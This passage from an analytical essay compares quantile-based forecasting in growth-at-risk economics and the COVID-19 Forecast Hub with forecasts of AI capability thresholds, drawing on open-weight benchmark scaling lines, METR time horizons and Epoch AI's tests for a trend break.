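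Adrian and colleagues also tried a simpler model, a bell curve whose mean and variance depend on the two inputs. It has six coefficients, compared with twelve for four quantile regressions, and it reproduced the same volatile lower tail and stable upper tail. Its forecasts scored only slightly worse. For a series much shorter than 172 points, modelling the centre and spread may therefore be a reasonable substitute for fitting the tail directly.

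The IMF used the method before the journal published it. Money and Banking's *GDP at Risk* (2017) describes how the IMF used quantile regression to estimate GDP at risk in its October 2017 report on global financial stability.

### Would it have warned of a recession?

To test the forecasts, Adrian and colleagues fitted the model to data up to the end of 1992, made forecasts for 1993, and repeated the process until 2015, adding one quarter of data at a time. The estimated quantiles were almost identical to those from the full sample, although the early fits used no data from the 2007–09 financial crisis. Forecasts that used financial conditions were often more accurate than forecasts from current growth alone, and rarely less accurate. Liberty Street Economics (2018), the New York Fed's blog, concluded that the procedure would have given well-calibrated forecasts in real time over the previous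 two decades.

The calibration result is only weak evidence for the model. The test had 92 one-quarter-ahead forecasts, so four or five outcomes should have fallen below the 5% quantile, and two more or two fewer could easily have occurred by chance. The year-ahead forecasts covered only about 23 separate years, in which the outcome should fall below a correct 5% quantile about once. Forecasts from current growth alone also passed the calibration test in the lower tail, so the test gives no reason to prefer the model with financial conditions. The test also used the final, revised data, which forecasters did not have at the time.

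In *When Is Growth at Risk?*, Plagborg-Møller, Reichlin and colleagues (2020) asked whether financial data add anything to a forecast that already uses other economic data. They extracted two factors from a large set of monthly US series. The global factor captures movements that all the series share, and the financial factor captures the remaining movements that the financial series share. They then repeated Adrian and colleagues' two steps using growth alone, growth and the global factor, and growth and both factors, to make forecasts from 1984 to 2019.

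None of the three versions gave a noticeable warning of a recession. At the start of 2008, they all assigned a low probability to the downturn then beginning. The forecasts that used the global factor widened only when financial stress jumped in the fourth quarter of 2008, by which time the recession was almost a year old. Adding the financial factor made almost no difference to forecasts one quarter ahead and gave a very small advantage four quarters ahead, only in some periods.

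Plagborg-Møller and colleagues then measured how precisely 177 quarters of US data determine the distribution of growth, assuming the model is correct. They could estimate the mean fairly well, but their estimates of the spread, asymmetry and tail fatness were so uncertain that the movements over time could have been noise. The estimated probability of a recession was reasonably precise, but it rose and fell only because the mean did. A forecaster who predicted the mean and put a constant spread around it would have issued much the same warnings.

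Including more countries gave the study more crises to work with, but no common rule emerged, because different variables mattered in different countries. The United States has had two banking crises since 1980, whereas the thirteen countries in the study had 99 country-years of banking crisis between 1980 and 2016. The best predictor of the spread, the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates, was significant in seven of the thirteen countries, by the lenient standard that the middle half of its estimated range excluded zero. Pooling AI benchmarks carries the same risk, because a relationship between training compute and the spread of scores on one test may not hold on another.

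Brownlees and Souza (2021), in *Backtesting global Growth-at-Risk*, compared quantile regression with a standard volatility model, GARCH(1,1), in 24 countries. GARCH uses no financial data. It sets the variance of growth from the last surprise, ε, and the last variance:

σ²_t = ω + αε²_{t−1} + βσ²_{t−1}.

Brownlees and Souza found that GARCH forecasts were about as accurate as those from quantile regression with financial data, and if anything more accurate. Adrian and colleagues had found that financial conditions made GARCH terms unnecessary in US data, but they were testing model fit rather than forecasts. A GARCH forecast widens only after a surprise, so its variance gives no notice of the first bad quarter. If quantile regression with financial data does no better overall, the advance notice it gives is probably worth little.

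### The replies, and the pandemic

Two economists replied to Plagborg-Møller and colleagues in comments published with the paper. Nellie Liang objected that the global factor contains financial data, so the test measured only what financial variables added beyond that factor. She ran quantile regressions on an index of real activity that contains no financial data and on the part of the Chicago financial index unrelated to that activity index. Tighter financial conditions still lowered the 5% quantile of next-quarter growth more than the median, by a statistically significant margin.

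Lucrezia Reichlin replied that the disagreement was not about data. In an earlier paper, she and two of the same co-authors had used exactly the data that Adrian and colleagues used and had also found that financial variables did little to improve forecasts. Liang's regressions describe the whole period after the fact, so they are good evidence that growth becomes more dispersed when finance is under stress. But the critics have better evidence on whether financial variables can give advance warning, though it comes from very few recessions.

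Liang also defended a more modest use, in stability reports where central banks identify weaknesses that would amplify a shock without claiming to predict the next crisis. Mark Gertler accepted the paper's negative result and showed that such weaknesses reveal little about timing. Across a panel of countries, a financial crisis followed two years of above-average credit growth 4.9% of the time and other periods 2.8% of the time. The risk was therefore three-quarters higher after a credit boom, but an alarm after every boom would be false about 95% of the time. Gertler concluded that policy should prepare the financial system for shocks that nobody can predict.

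COVID-19 provided a test soon afterwards. Plagborg-Møller and colleagues computed the forecasts their models would have given at the start of February, March and April 2020. The forecast distributions hardly moved unless the models included financial data, and even then they shifted downward only in the April forecast, after lockdowns had begun. The first official estimate for the first quarter was a fall in GDP of 4.8% at an annual rate, and no model came close to predicting the scale of the downturn. Financial data helped mainly because they arrive within a day of the month's end, while figures on employment and production take days or weeks longer.

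Economists kept using the framework after the pandemic. *Transmission Growth-at-Risk* (Ma, Stebunovs and Temesvary, 2026), a Federal Reserve Board discussion paper, applies it to the effect of foreign financial vulnerabilities on US growth. Continued use does not show that the method is accurate, and too few quarters have passed since 2020 to tell whether it has become more reliable.

### The COVID-19 Forecast Hub

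Epidemic forecasters found out much sooner how accurate their forecasts were. In April 2020 the CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts from universities, companies, government agencies and individuals. By May 2022 it held over 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*.

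Teams submitted quantiles of the number of new cases or deaths in each location, usually for each of the next four weeks. These included the bounds of the 50%, 80% and 95% intervals, so the highest was at least the 97.5% quantile. Evaluators scored the forecasts with the weighted interval score, which, with its usual weights, is twice the average pinball loss over the submitted quantiles. The Hub combined eligible submissions into an ensemble forecast, which the CDC published.

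For comparison, the Hub ran a deliberately naive baseline. Its median forecast for every future week was the latest reported count, and its spread came from past week-to-week changes.

Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, assessed 28 models of deaths, including an ensemble and a baseline, over 79 weeks from April 2020 to October 2021. The ensemble was the most accurate, with a score 39% better than the baseline's, and its 95% intervals covered 90% of outcomes in the 50 states. Half of the models covered less than 80%, and three covered only about a third. The baseline covered 88%, a higher share than 24 of the other 27 models. Most teams' intervals were narrower than the baseline's, and narrower than their accuracy justified.

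Cases were harder to forecast than deaths. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* evaluates 9.7 million forecasts made between July 2020 and December 2021. Only one team's 95% intervals covered at least 90% of outcomes at all three levels (national, state and county). Some teams' 95% intervals covered as few as 23%. No team's 50% intervals covered more than 36% of outcomes at any level.

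The ensemble's average coverage also concealed large differences between calm periods and surges. These are results for its 95% intervals.

| Forecasts | Share of outcomes inside the interval |
|---|---|
| Deaths, all 50 states, April 2020 – October 2021 | 90% |
| Deaths, selected waves in Louisiana and Michigan | 95% or more |
| Deaths, selected waves in North Dakota and Florida | below 80% |
| Cases one week ahead, states and territories, November 2020 | below 50% |
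| Cases, last forecasts posted by the CDC, December 2021 | below half of locations |

The Louisiana and Michigan intervals achieved their coverage by being very wide. In all four examples, the forecasts were too low while deaths were rising and too high while they were falling.

After case forecasts repeatedly failed during surges, the CDC stopped posting them in December 2021, as the Omicron variant was spreading. The last set it posted had the worst scores of the whole period.

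Selecting the surges afterwards somewhat exaggerates how badly the forecasts failed, as it does for electricity price spikes. Cramer and colleagues warn that judging forecasts only at turning points would reward a model that constantly predicted extreme changes. A single shock can also make most of the states' forecasts fail at once, as with Amazon's products. But hospitals most need reliable upper quantiles during surges.

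### Why upper quantiles failed when growth changed

Epidemics grow by multiplication, so a change in the growth rate compounds. Suppose weekly cases have been level at about 1,000, with random changes from week to week of about 10%. If the changes are independent, the spread of the logarithm of cases grows with the square root of the number of weeks, h. The 97.5% quantile is then

1,000 × exp(1.96 × 0.10 × √h),

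or 1,217 cases after one week and 1,480 after four. Now suppose that a new variant makes cases grow by 30% a week. They reach 1,300 after one week and 2,856 after four, almost twice the upper quantile.

On a log scale, the new growth adds 0.26 every week, or 0.26h after h weeks, while the distance from the median to the upper quantile grows only in proportion to √h. The shortfall therefore grows with the horizon. Cramer and colleagues found the same pattern in the selected waves, where coverage was lower and bias was worse four weeks ahead than one week ahead. A few teams forecast up to 20 weeks ahead, and their scores worsened with the horizon mostly because of larger penalties for forecasts that were too low.

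The effect on a warning date is large. Suppose local hospitals can cope with up to 1,400 cases a week. The upper quantile reaches that limit after about three weeks, but with the new variant, cases reach it in nine days.

A sudden decline also makes forecasts miss, but by fewer cases than a surge does. If cases shrink each week by the same factor by which they grew in the example, they fall to 350 after four weeks, which is 650 below the median forecast, while the surge ends 1,856 above it. Pinball loss grows with the size of a miss, which helps explain why most models in the study of deaths incurred more loss from forecasts that were too low than from those that were too high.

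The Hub asked for forecasts that allowed for every possible change in policy, behaviour and the virus, but most teams made forecasts conditional on their own assumptions, and some assumed that current trends would continue. Only seven of the 28 models of deaths included an explicit assumption that social distancing or other behaviour would change. A 97.5% quantile computed on the assumption that the trend continues leaves out the main way the outcome could exceed that quantile. The upper quantile of an AI forecast has the same fault if the forecast's spread comes only from scatter around a fitted trend.

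Combining models doesn't remove an error that they share. The ensemble was the most consistent forecaster of deaths because one team's mistakes often offset another's. When nearly every team expected the recent trend to continue, they erred in the same direction, and the ensemble's upper quantile was also too low.

Forecasters of COVID-19 deaths could use rising cases as an early sign of rising deaths, because people who die of the disease have usually tested positive some time before. Of the 28 models, 24 used case counts. Forecasters of cases had no such clear leading signal. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* reports that internet searches, medical claims and online surveys improved case forecasts only modestly and that studies of wastewater data had mixed results.

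Without a leading signal, the forecasts mostly lagged behind the epidemic. A forecast counted as predicting an increase if its 25% quantile was above the latest count, meaning it gave at least a 75% chance of a rise. Only a minority of forecasts for weeks of rising transmission met this standard. Forecasts of an increase were most common for weeks when the epidemic was peaking.

### Two guides to an AI series

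Forecast errors compound in a frontier AI measure that grows exponentially, as they do in an epidemic, but changes in the growth rate may be much harder to detect. Suppose a series that doubles every six months, with independent random changes of about 15% a month, starts doubling every four months. After a year it is eight times its starting value instead of four, which puts the median outcome just above the old forecast's 90% line. Yet the faster trend adds only about 6% a month, less than half the usual noise. Even a forecaster who knew the old growth rate exactly would need about 27 months of data at the new rate before the average monthly gain was two standard errors above the old one. In the epidemic example, the jump in growth was more than two and a half times the weekly noise, so a single week of data was enough.

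So the Hub's forecasters had an easier task than AI forecasters in one respect. Their trends broke more often, but they could see each break within weeks and use data from earlier waves and other states to estimate how large the next might be. An AI series with one or two past breaks offers little basis for such an estimate. In that respect it is closer to growth-at-risk, where many decades of data contain a handful of recessions. Plagborg-Møller and colleagues' estimates suggest that such a series can support a forecast of the centre but hardly any claim about how the tail changes over time.

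Extra predictors would help only if they changed before the outcome being forecast. Case counts helped to forecast deaths because cases are recorded before deaths. Financial conditions did little for recession forecasts because they mostly worsened along with the economy. Spending on chips and data centres might be a useful early predictor for AI, since developers have to build computing capacity before they can train larger models. It would not provide early warning if progress sped up because of better algorithms.

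Acting on a warning can also make later warnings harder to trust or check. When credit spreads jumped in March 2020, the Federal Reserve promised to buy corporate bonds, and spreads fell. Gertler thought the intervention was right but had probably made spreads less informative about the economy. Cramer and colleagues describe a similar loop in epidemics, where a forecast may change the behaviour it is meant to predict. If a developer delays a model because a forecast put it close to a dangerous threshold, the forecast date will pass without a crossing, and nobody will be able to tell from that outcome whether the upper quantile was too high.

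## Open-weight models: upper quantiles of benchmark scores at a given training compute

Developers have released thousands of language models whose weights anyone can download, and many of these open-weight models have been scored on the same benchmarks. Their scores give quantile regression far more AI data than any single record series does. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used them to fit 98% lines for benchmark scores, with training compute as the input instead of the date. They wanted to show developers what score a model could reach with a given training budget. A regulator might use the same lines for early warning by finding the training compute at which the 98% line reaches a worrying score and watching models trained with that much.

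### Fitting the 98% line

Most of the data come from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that scored every submitted model on six benchmarks until it closed in March 2025. Zhang and colleagues took scores for about 5,000 models from public leaderboards and evaluated about 2,400 more models themselves.

A developer first pretrains a base model on a large body of text. That developer or others then adapt it through post-training, for example by teaching it to follow instructions. The study counts only pretraining compute, at about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A base model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore counts as about 7 × 10^23 operations. Every model adapted from it gets the same figure, however much compute its post-training used.

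With z as the logarithm of compute, the 98% line is an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

q(z) = y₀ + L / (1 + e^−(a + βz)).

The line starts near a floor y₀, rises as compute grows, and levels off at y₀ + L, which cannot exceed 100%. The slope β cannot be negative, so more compute never lowers the line.

Zhang and colleagues fitted the four parameters with a smoothed version of the pinball loss. For a score that differs from the line by u = y − q, the smoothed loss is

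(1/κ) log(1 + e^κu) + (τ − 1)u, with τ = 0.98 and κ = 50.

This is almost the same as ordinary pinball loss except near the line, where a curve replaces the sharp corner to make the loss easier for a computer to minimise.

But the smoothing also raises the line. A true 98% quantile has 2% of scores above it, whereas the smoothed loss is lowest where the average of 1/(1 + e^−κu) is 2%, and scores just below the line add to that average. A score two points below the line counts as about a quarter of an exceedance, and one four points below as about an eighth. If scores at some level of compute follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 points, the true 98% quantile is 10.3 points above the mean. The smoothed line is about 12.7 points above the mean, and only about 0.5% of models score above the line. Lines fitted to the study's full released data are also too high, with about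 99.4% of scores below them on average, so the "98%" label is only approximate.

The thousands of models also provide less information about compute than the same number of independent models would, because many share a base model. Only 26 base models have ten or more entries in any of the four periods the study compares, and Llama 3 8B has 633. Large base models are scarcer. Llama 3 70B had 26 derivatives in the first period, so we would expect only about 0.5 of them to score above a correct 98% line. The line therefore depends heavily on the assumed S-shape at the high end of the compute range.

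### Three tests on later models

Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard models into four periods, the first running up to June 2024 and the other three covering the quarters from then to March 2025. They fitted the lines to one period and tested them on the next, which gave three tests for each benchmark. They compared the sigmoid with a constant that ignores compute, a separate constant for each range of compute, and a more flexible rising curve called an I-spline. The results are averaged over all six benchmarks and three tests.

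| Type of line | Coverage error, same period | Coverage error, next period | Pinball loss, next period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 4.1 points | 3.6 points | 0.00623 |
| Constant for each compute range | 1.7 points | 2.8 points | 0.00500 |
| I-spline | 1.8 points | 2.4 points | 0.00492 |
| Sigmoid | 1.8 points | 2.2 points | 0.00493 |

The sigmoid had the smallest coverage error on later models, and its pinball loss was nearly the same as the I-spline's. Its loss was 21% lower than that of the constant, which ignores compute, so compute was useful for prediction.

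An error of 2.2 points is large when only 2% of models should exceed the line. If coverage is two points too high, no model exceeds the line, and if it is two points too low, twice the intended number do. A useless line set at 100% everywhere would have a coverage error of exactly 2 points throughout, which is better than the sigmoid's average. Pinball loss penalizes such a line. If the average score were 40%, the line's loss would be about 0.012, more than twice the sigmoid's.

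Part of the 2.2-point error is probably due to chance. The researchers measured coverage separately in several ranges of compute and averaged the absolute errors. In a range with 50 models, even a perfect 98% line would usually have zero, one or two models above it, and its average error would be about 1.5 points.

Results for individual benchmarks are more informative. Zhang and colleagues published their code and data, which give the share of models in each later period that scored above the line fitted to the previous period, pooled over the three tests. The second column gives the height at 10^24 operations of the 98% line fitted to all periods together.

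| Benchmark | 98% line at 10^24 operations | Later models above the earlier line (target 2%) |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 82.8% | 2.6% |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 70.0% | 0.8% |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge in many subjects) | 56.3% | 0.6% |
| MATH Level 5 (hard competition problems) | 53.9% | 4.8% |
| MUSR (multi-step reasoning) | 53.5% | 0.5% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.4% | 0.4% |

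On BBH, MMLU-Pro, MUSR and GPQA, coverage stayed within two points of the target, and the study describes these lines as stable. But fewer than half the intended number of models exceeded them, so the lines were too high, probably in large part because of smoothing. For early warning, a line that is too high is the safer error, though it makes warnings come earlier than their stated probability implies. On MATH Level 5, more than twice the intended share of models exceeded the line, even though smoothing had, if anything, raised it. On IFEval, too many models exceeded the line, mainly in the first test.

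The other four lines were stable partly because the population of models changed little between tests. Of the early-2025 models whose base model is in the study's list, 89% used one that was already common in the previous quarter. The developers of those models could improve on earlier scores only through post-training. The tests also covered forecasts only one quarter ahead, but someone preparing for a threshold may need a forecast a year ahead.

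The lines were much less stable on the six benchmarks from the leaderboard's first version. Scores on several tests, including the grade-school mathematics test GSM8K, rose a lot between the first and second periods. By the third, progress had levelled off on all six, and extra compute brought little or no gain on five. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these tests were too old or that their questions had leaked into training data.

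The test on the additional models extends to March 2026. The lines fitted to the leaderboard stayed above the best new scores on most tasks, with exceptions mainly on MATH Level 5. The study reports this as a success, which is right for an upper bound. But a correct 98% line should have about 48 of 2,400 models above it, so a line that is above even the best model is too high for the models tested.

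Many of those models were also not very new. The dataset's Hugging Face page lists about 2,450 entries, while the study's breakdown by base model covers 1,346. Of those 1,346, 171 are based on named base models from families absent from the leaderboard (Qwen3, Gemma 3 and SmolLM3), and each of those three base models has at most 4 billion parameters. Most of the rest are more derivatives of base models such as Mistral 7B and Llama 3, so they provide little evidence about how a new generation of large models will perform.

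### Why the mathematics line moved

Zhang and colleagues fitted a second statistical model to measure how much the lines moved at a fixed model size. It relates the log-odds of the 98% quantile to the logarithm of the number of parameters and a smooth time trend, and allows the effect of size to change in the late period. For models with 13 billion parameters, the fitted 98% line rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro between the earliest and latest dates in the data.

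Anyone who used the early line to rule out strong mathematics in small models would have been wrong by about 90 points. The movement looked mild in the quarterly tests because the line was refitted before each one. An unrevised line would have fallen further behind each quarter.

The two endpoints are values from a fitted trend, and estimates at the edges of the data are usually the least certain. Models with the same number of parameters can also differ in training compute. If a later developer trains a 13-billion-parameter model on nine times as much text, it uses nine times the compute, and its higher score may come entirely from that compute rather than from better methods. Leaked questions could also raise scores. The study compared scores on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, with scores on an older test and found no clear evidence that the AIME scores were inflated. That comparison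 cannot detect leaks from the older test, whose questions were public before any of the models came out.

Still, the quarterly tests, which held compute constant, also found that the MATH line was rising. Better post-training may explain this, since it could raise mathematics scores a long way without more pretraining compute. Base models scored far below the 98% line for adapted models with the same compute on MATH Level 5 and IFEval, but fairly close to it on MMLU-Pro, where post-training added little.

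Other evidence supports using compute as the main input for MMLU-Pro. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) relates scores on that test to compute, release date and developer, and finds that growth in compute is the main source of progress at the frontier. A line fitted to compute is thus a better guide to knowledge than to skills that developers can teach in post-training, and a regulator worried about such skills would have least reason to trust it.

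### A quantile across models and a quantile across futures

The study's 98% line describes existing models. A model picked at random from those with a given training compute has a 98% chance of scoring at or below the line. Early warning instead requires quantiles for the best model's score at some future date, which describe how that score might vary across possible futures.

A randomly chosen model has only a 2% chance of exceeding the line, yet the study presents the line as the performance that a developer can expect "to achieve with high probability" at a given compute. If each attempt were an independent draw from the same population, a developer would need 149 attempts for a 95% chance that at least one would exceed the line. A skilled developer would need fewer because its models are not typical of the population.

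Suppose n models come out at the same compute, and their scores are independent draws from a distribution F. The best score is at or below m only if all n are, so

P(best ≤ m) = F(m)ⁿ.

The next table applies this to a perfectly calibrated 98% line. Its last column gives the 90% line for the best model, which is the quantile across models that the best model has a 10% chance of exceeding.

| Number of models | Chance that the best exceeds the 98% line | Quantile across models equal to the best model's 90% line |
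|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 90% |
| 10 | 18% | 98.95% |
| 50 | 64% | 99.79% |
| 100 | 87% | 99.89% |
| 500 | over 99.9% | 99.98% |

With 100 models, the best one will probably score above the 98% quantile across models, so it is a mistake to treat that quantile as a 98% upper limit on the best score. The correct 90% upper limit on the best score is close to the 99.9% quantile across models, and estimating that quantile directly would take thousands of models at similar compute. Models that share a base model tend to have similar scores, so 100 derivatives may behave like far fewer independent draws. That would narrow the gap between a quantile across models and the same quantile for the best model, but nobody knows by how much.

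The formula also assumes that F is known and stays the same. If most developers adopt a new training method, next year's scores may all shift upward together. Suppose scores at a given training compute vary around their average with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the average is expected to reach 50 next year. If the average were certain to be 50, the 90% line for the best of 100 models would be about 65. If the average had a standard deviation of 8 points, the 90% line would be about 73.

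Data on more models from the same year would make the figure of 5 more precise but would not help estimate the 8, which has to be estimated from how the distribution moved in the past. The study has only three quarterly movements for each benchmark, so thousands of open-weight models reduce the uncertainty that matters most for a warning date little more than one short series would.

### High quantile or maximum

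Zhang and colleagues considered fitting a curve to the best score at each level of compute but rejected the idea. The best score in a group depends on how many models the group contains, even if the distribution of scores stays the same. Some base models have hundreds of derivatives and others about ten, so the curve would reflect the popularity of base models as well as the effect of compute. It would also have no target coverage to test, whereas a 98% quantile line can be tested by counting how many later models exceed it.

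They were also worried about outlier scores. One model built on Llama 3.2 1B scored 83% on BBH and 48% on MATH Level 5, while the second-best models with the same base scored 36% and 8%. The model's name includes the word "Benchmaxx", which suggests that its developer aimed for high test scores rather than general ability. The researchers did not investigate the cause, but they note that other developers usually reproduce a real improvement, while an isolated spike may come from leaked test questions. One such score barely moves a 98th-percentile line fitted to many models.

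These are good reasons for a developer who wants to know what a competent team can achieve. But a threshold crossing depends on the maximum score. If the threshold marks the ability to help someone build a weapon, one model above it is enough, even if the other 99 are below it. Releasing more models makes a crossing more likely, so a forecast has to include the number released.

The number of models released can have a large effect on the top score. If scores follow a bell curve with an average of 40 and a standard deviation of 5, the 98% line is at 50.3 whether developers release 100 models or 500. But the median top score rises from 52.3 with 100 models to 55.0 with 500, and the chance that at least one model reaches a threshold of 55 rises from about 13% to 49%.

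A harmless model can score above the threshold if benchmark answers leaked into its training data. The remedy is to retest the top-scoring models, as with lucky scores, but on new questions. Replacing the maximum score with a quantile would remove false crossings but also hide real ones, because the first model to reach a dangerous ability will also be an outlier until others catch up.

Zhang and colleagues developed a way to choose which models to evaluate using only their size and training compute. It recovered nearly the same 98% lines at about 20% of the full evaluation cost, which would let a monitor refit the lines more often. However, a sample chosen without looking at scores can easily leave out the best model, so it can't replace testing the likely leaders.

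### From compute to a date

A forecaster has to predict how much compute developers will use to turn a line like the study's into a crossing date. For frontier models, this usually means extrapolating beyond the largest training run so far. Zhang and colleagues compared each line only with later models inside the range of compute it was fitted to, so they did not test such extrapolation. Beyond that range, the forecast depends on where the sigmoid levels off, and there are too few large models to estimate that level well.

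Krajewski et al. (2026), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, tested extrapolation by training models with up to 17 billion parameters in controlled experiments and using the smaller runs to predict accuracy at training budgets up to 6.7 times larger. Compute can therefore be used to predict scores somewhat beyond the observed range when one team controls the training. But they predicted the accuracy of a model trained in a known way, while a regulator needs an upper limit on the scores of models trained by many developers with methods that may not exist yet.

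Zhang and colleagues also fitted lines to frontier models, including closed ones, but had fewer scores. They found that scores rose clearly with compute on GPQA Diamond, a harder subset of GPQA, but found no such pattern on MATH Level 5 or a mock version of the AIME competition. A forecast of frontier mathematics scores from training compute alone would therefore have had almost no basis.

Even on a test where compute matters, the compute needed for a given score falls as methods improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single capability scale. It uses families of Llama models to estimate how capability grows with compute, and finds that the training compute needed to reach a given level fell about sixfold a year. Estimates from the three families ranged from no reduction to a fiftyfold reduction.

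That uncertainty greatly affects the dates. Suppose a 98% line reaches a threshold at ten times the compute of today's largest model, and the largest training runs grow fourfold a year. These are the times until the largest model reaches the equivalent of that compute.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time until the line reaches the threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 20 months |
| Sixfold | 9 months |
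| Fiftyfold | 5 months |

A developer who needs six months to prepare would have more than a year to spare in the first case and would already be late in the last. Ho and colleagues assume that the fall is equally fast at every scale, but had too little data to test this. In the additional models Zhang and colleagues evaluated, the MATH line rose mainly at high compute, so the assumption may fail at the scale of the next frontier models.

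Training compute also leaves out the computation a model uses while answering. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) measures success rates as the budget for this computation grows. On most of its benchmarks, including tests of hacking and advanced mathematics, newer models scored higher at the largest budget tested and tended to start succeeding at smaller budgets. A score measured with a small budget can therefore understate what a model can do. If a threshold concerns what users can get a model to do, a model already on the market may cross it without further training once someone pays for a longer run.

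## METR time horizons: a short series whose trend changed

Unlike the benchmark scores in the previous section, METR's time horizons have no maximum and follow the leading models over time, so a forecaster can extrapolate them to a date without first predicting training compute. But the trend is based on fewer than twenty record-setting models. Growth also sped up in 2024, and METR's headline figure from March 2025 averaged in the slower years before 2024.

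### From task results to a time horizon

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program scores each answer. To measure a task's length, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt it and takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that a task typically gets about four human attempts. METR had no valid timings for 29% of the 228 tasks in the suite the paper studied, so it used an expert's estimate for those.

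Each AI model then attempts every task several times, usually six. For each model, METR fits the curve

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t,

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a skilled human t minutes. The 50% horizon is the length at which p is one half, which is where log₂ t = α/β. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the model succeeds four times in five.

*The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) gives METR's time horizons for a model released in April 2026 as 17.4 hours at 50% success and 3.1 hours at 80%. The odds of success fall from 4 to 1 at 3.1 hours to even at 17.4 hours, which is about 2.5 doublings of task length. Each doubling therefore multiplies the model's odds by about 0.57.

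METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore does not mean that a model succeeds half the time on every two-hour task. It also does not mean that the model can work unattended for two hours.

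Repeated runs of a model on the same task add less information than independent runs would. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's runs on a task had the same result 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. The precision of a horizon estimate depends mainly on how many tasks are near the model's limit, and the best models have few such tasks. METR's January 2026 update included 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but only five had measured human times.

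### A falling doubling time

METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon against release date, using only models that set a record. The January update includes 17 such models on the old task suite and 11 on the new one. METR has published the following doubling times, shown here with the growth each implies.

| Models covered | Task suite | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
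| 2019–2025 | old | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 onwards | old | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| 2023 onwards | new | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 onwards | new | 89 days | 17 times |
| Update of November 2026 | newer, with longer tasks | about 3.6 months | 10 times |

METR gave the first doubling time, about 7 months, when it introduced the measure in March 2025. The last comes from METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It is longer than the 89 days measured from 2024 onwards, so the table doesn't show growth speeding up with every update.

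Part of the change in doubling time from 165 to 131 days came from changes to the test suite. METR removed 15 tasks, added 73 and revised 53, then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The horizon of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and that of Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, rose from 289 to 320. Although neither model had changed, a line through these two gives a doubling time of 172 days on the old suite and 151 on the new one.

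METR points out that the new doubling time of 131 days is inside the 95% interval of 129 to 211 days around the old estimate of 165. But that interval describes how much the estimate would vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites overlap heavily. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) counts 155 shared tasks and concludes that the releases are not independent replications. The difference between the two estimates illustrates for forecasters that a series can appear to accelerate because someone improved the test.

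### Epoch AI's tests for a break

The research group Epoch AI tested whether the trend had really changed. In an early estimate, based on models released up to December 2025, it found that growth in METR's time horizons had sped up by 40% in October 2024. It also found that growth in its own capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, had sped up by 90% in April 2024.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) ran a fuller test, comparing eight curves on four measures of progress: the capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. One curve was a single straight line. Another used one line for reasoning models (those trained to work through a problem at length before answering) and one for all other models. A third was a line that could bend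 at a breakpoint if a statistical criterion was met. The other five allowed growth to speed up smoothly, and the fastest of them reached infinity at a finite date.

A curve with more parameters nearly always fits past data better, so Epoch AI judged the curves on data not used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the early part of a series, measured its errors on later models, then added one observation to the early part and repeated the process. For METR's horizons, the first training set ended in January 2024. Epoch AI recorded the error for the next model and for all models within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It had chosen in advance to use the six-month window as the main test.

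Separate lines for reasoning and other models did best across the capabilities index, METR's horizons and the mathematics index. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best. Progress may not have accelerated on this kind of work, where models get only five attempts and no outside tools. But the data include only about a year of models from before reasoning models, so a break would be hard to detect.

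The evidence for a break is good, since three measures agree and the result held under several ways of preparing the data. The size of the break is much less certain. Several of the smoothly accelerating curves predicted almost as well on individual measures, and Epoch AI says it cannot pin down a growth rate. Growth 40% faster would shorten a 7-month doubling time to 5 months, while growth two to three times as fast would shorten it to between 2.3 and 3.5 months.

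These tests are also less useful to a forecaster than the phrase "data they had not yet seen" suggests. Epoch AI chose in 2026 to separate reasoning models, when it already knew that they mattered. A forecaster in January 2024 had no reasoning models to fit a second line to. All eight curves are also central forecasts, which Epoch AI scored by squared error. It did not test whether an upper quantile around any of them would have had the right coverage.

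### The 8-hour crossing

In March 2025 the record time horizon was about one hour, held by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. To reach a threshold of 8 hours, about one working day, the record had to double three times.

At 7 months per doubling, that takes 21 months and puts the crossing in December 2026 (late October 2026 using METR's more exact figure of 196 days). At 4 months per doubling, it takes 12 months and puts the crossing in March 2026. The record passed 8 hours in February 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's estimate for that model was about 12 hours.

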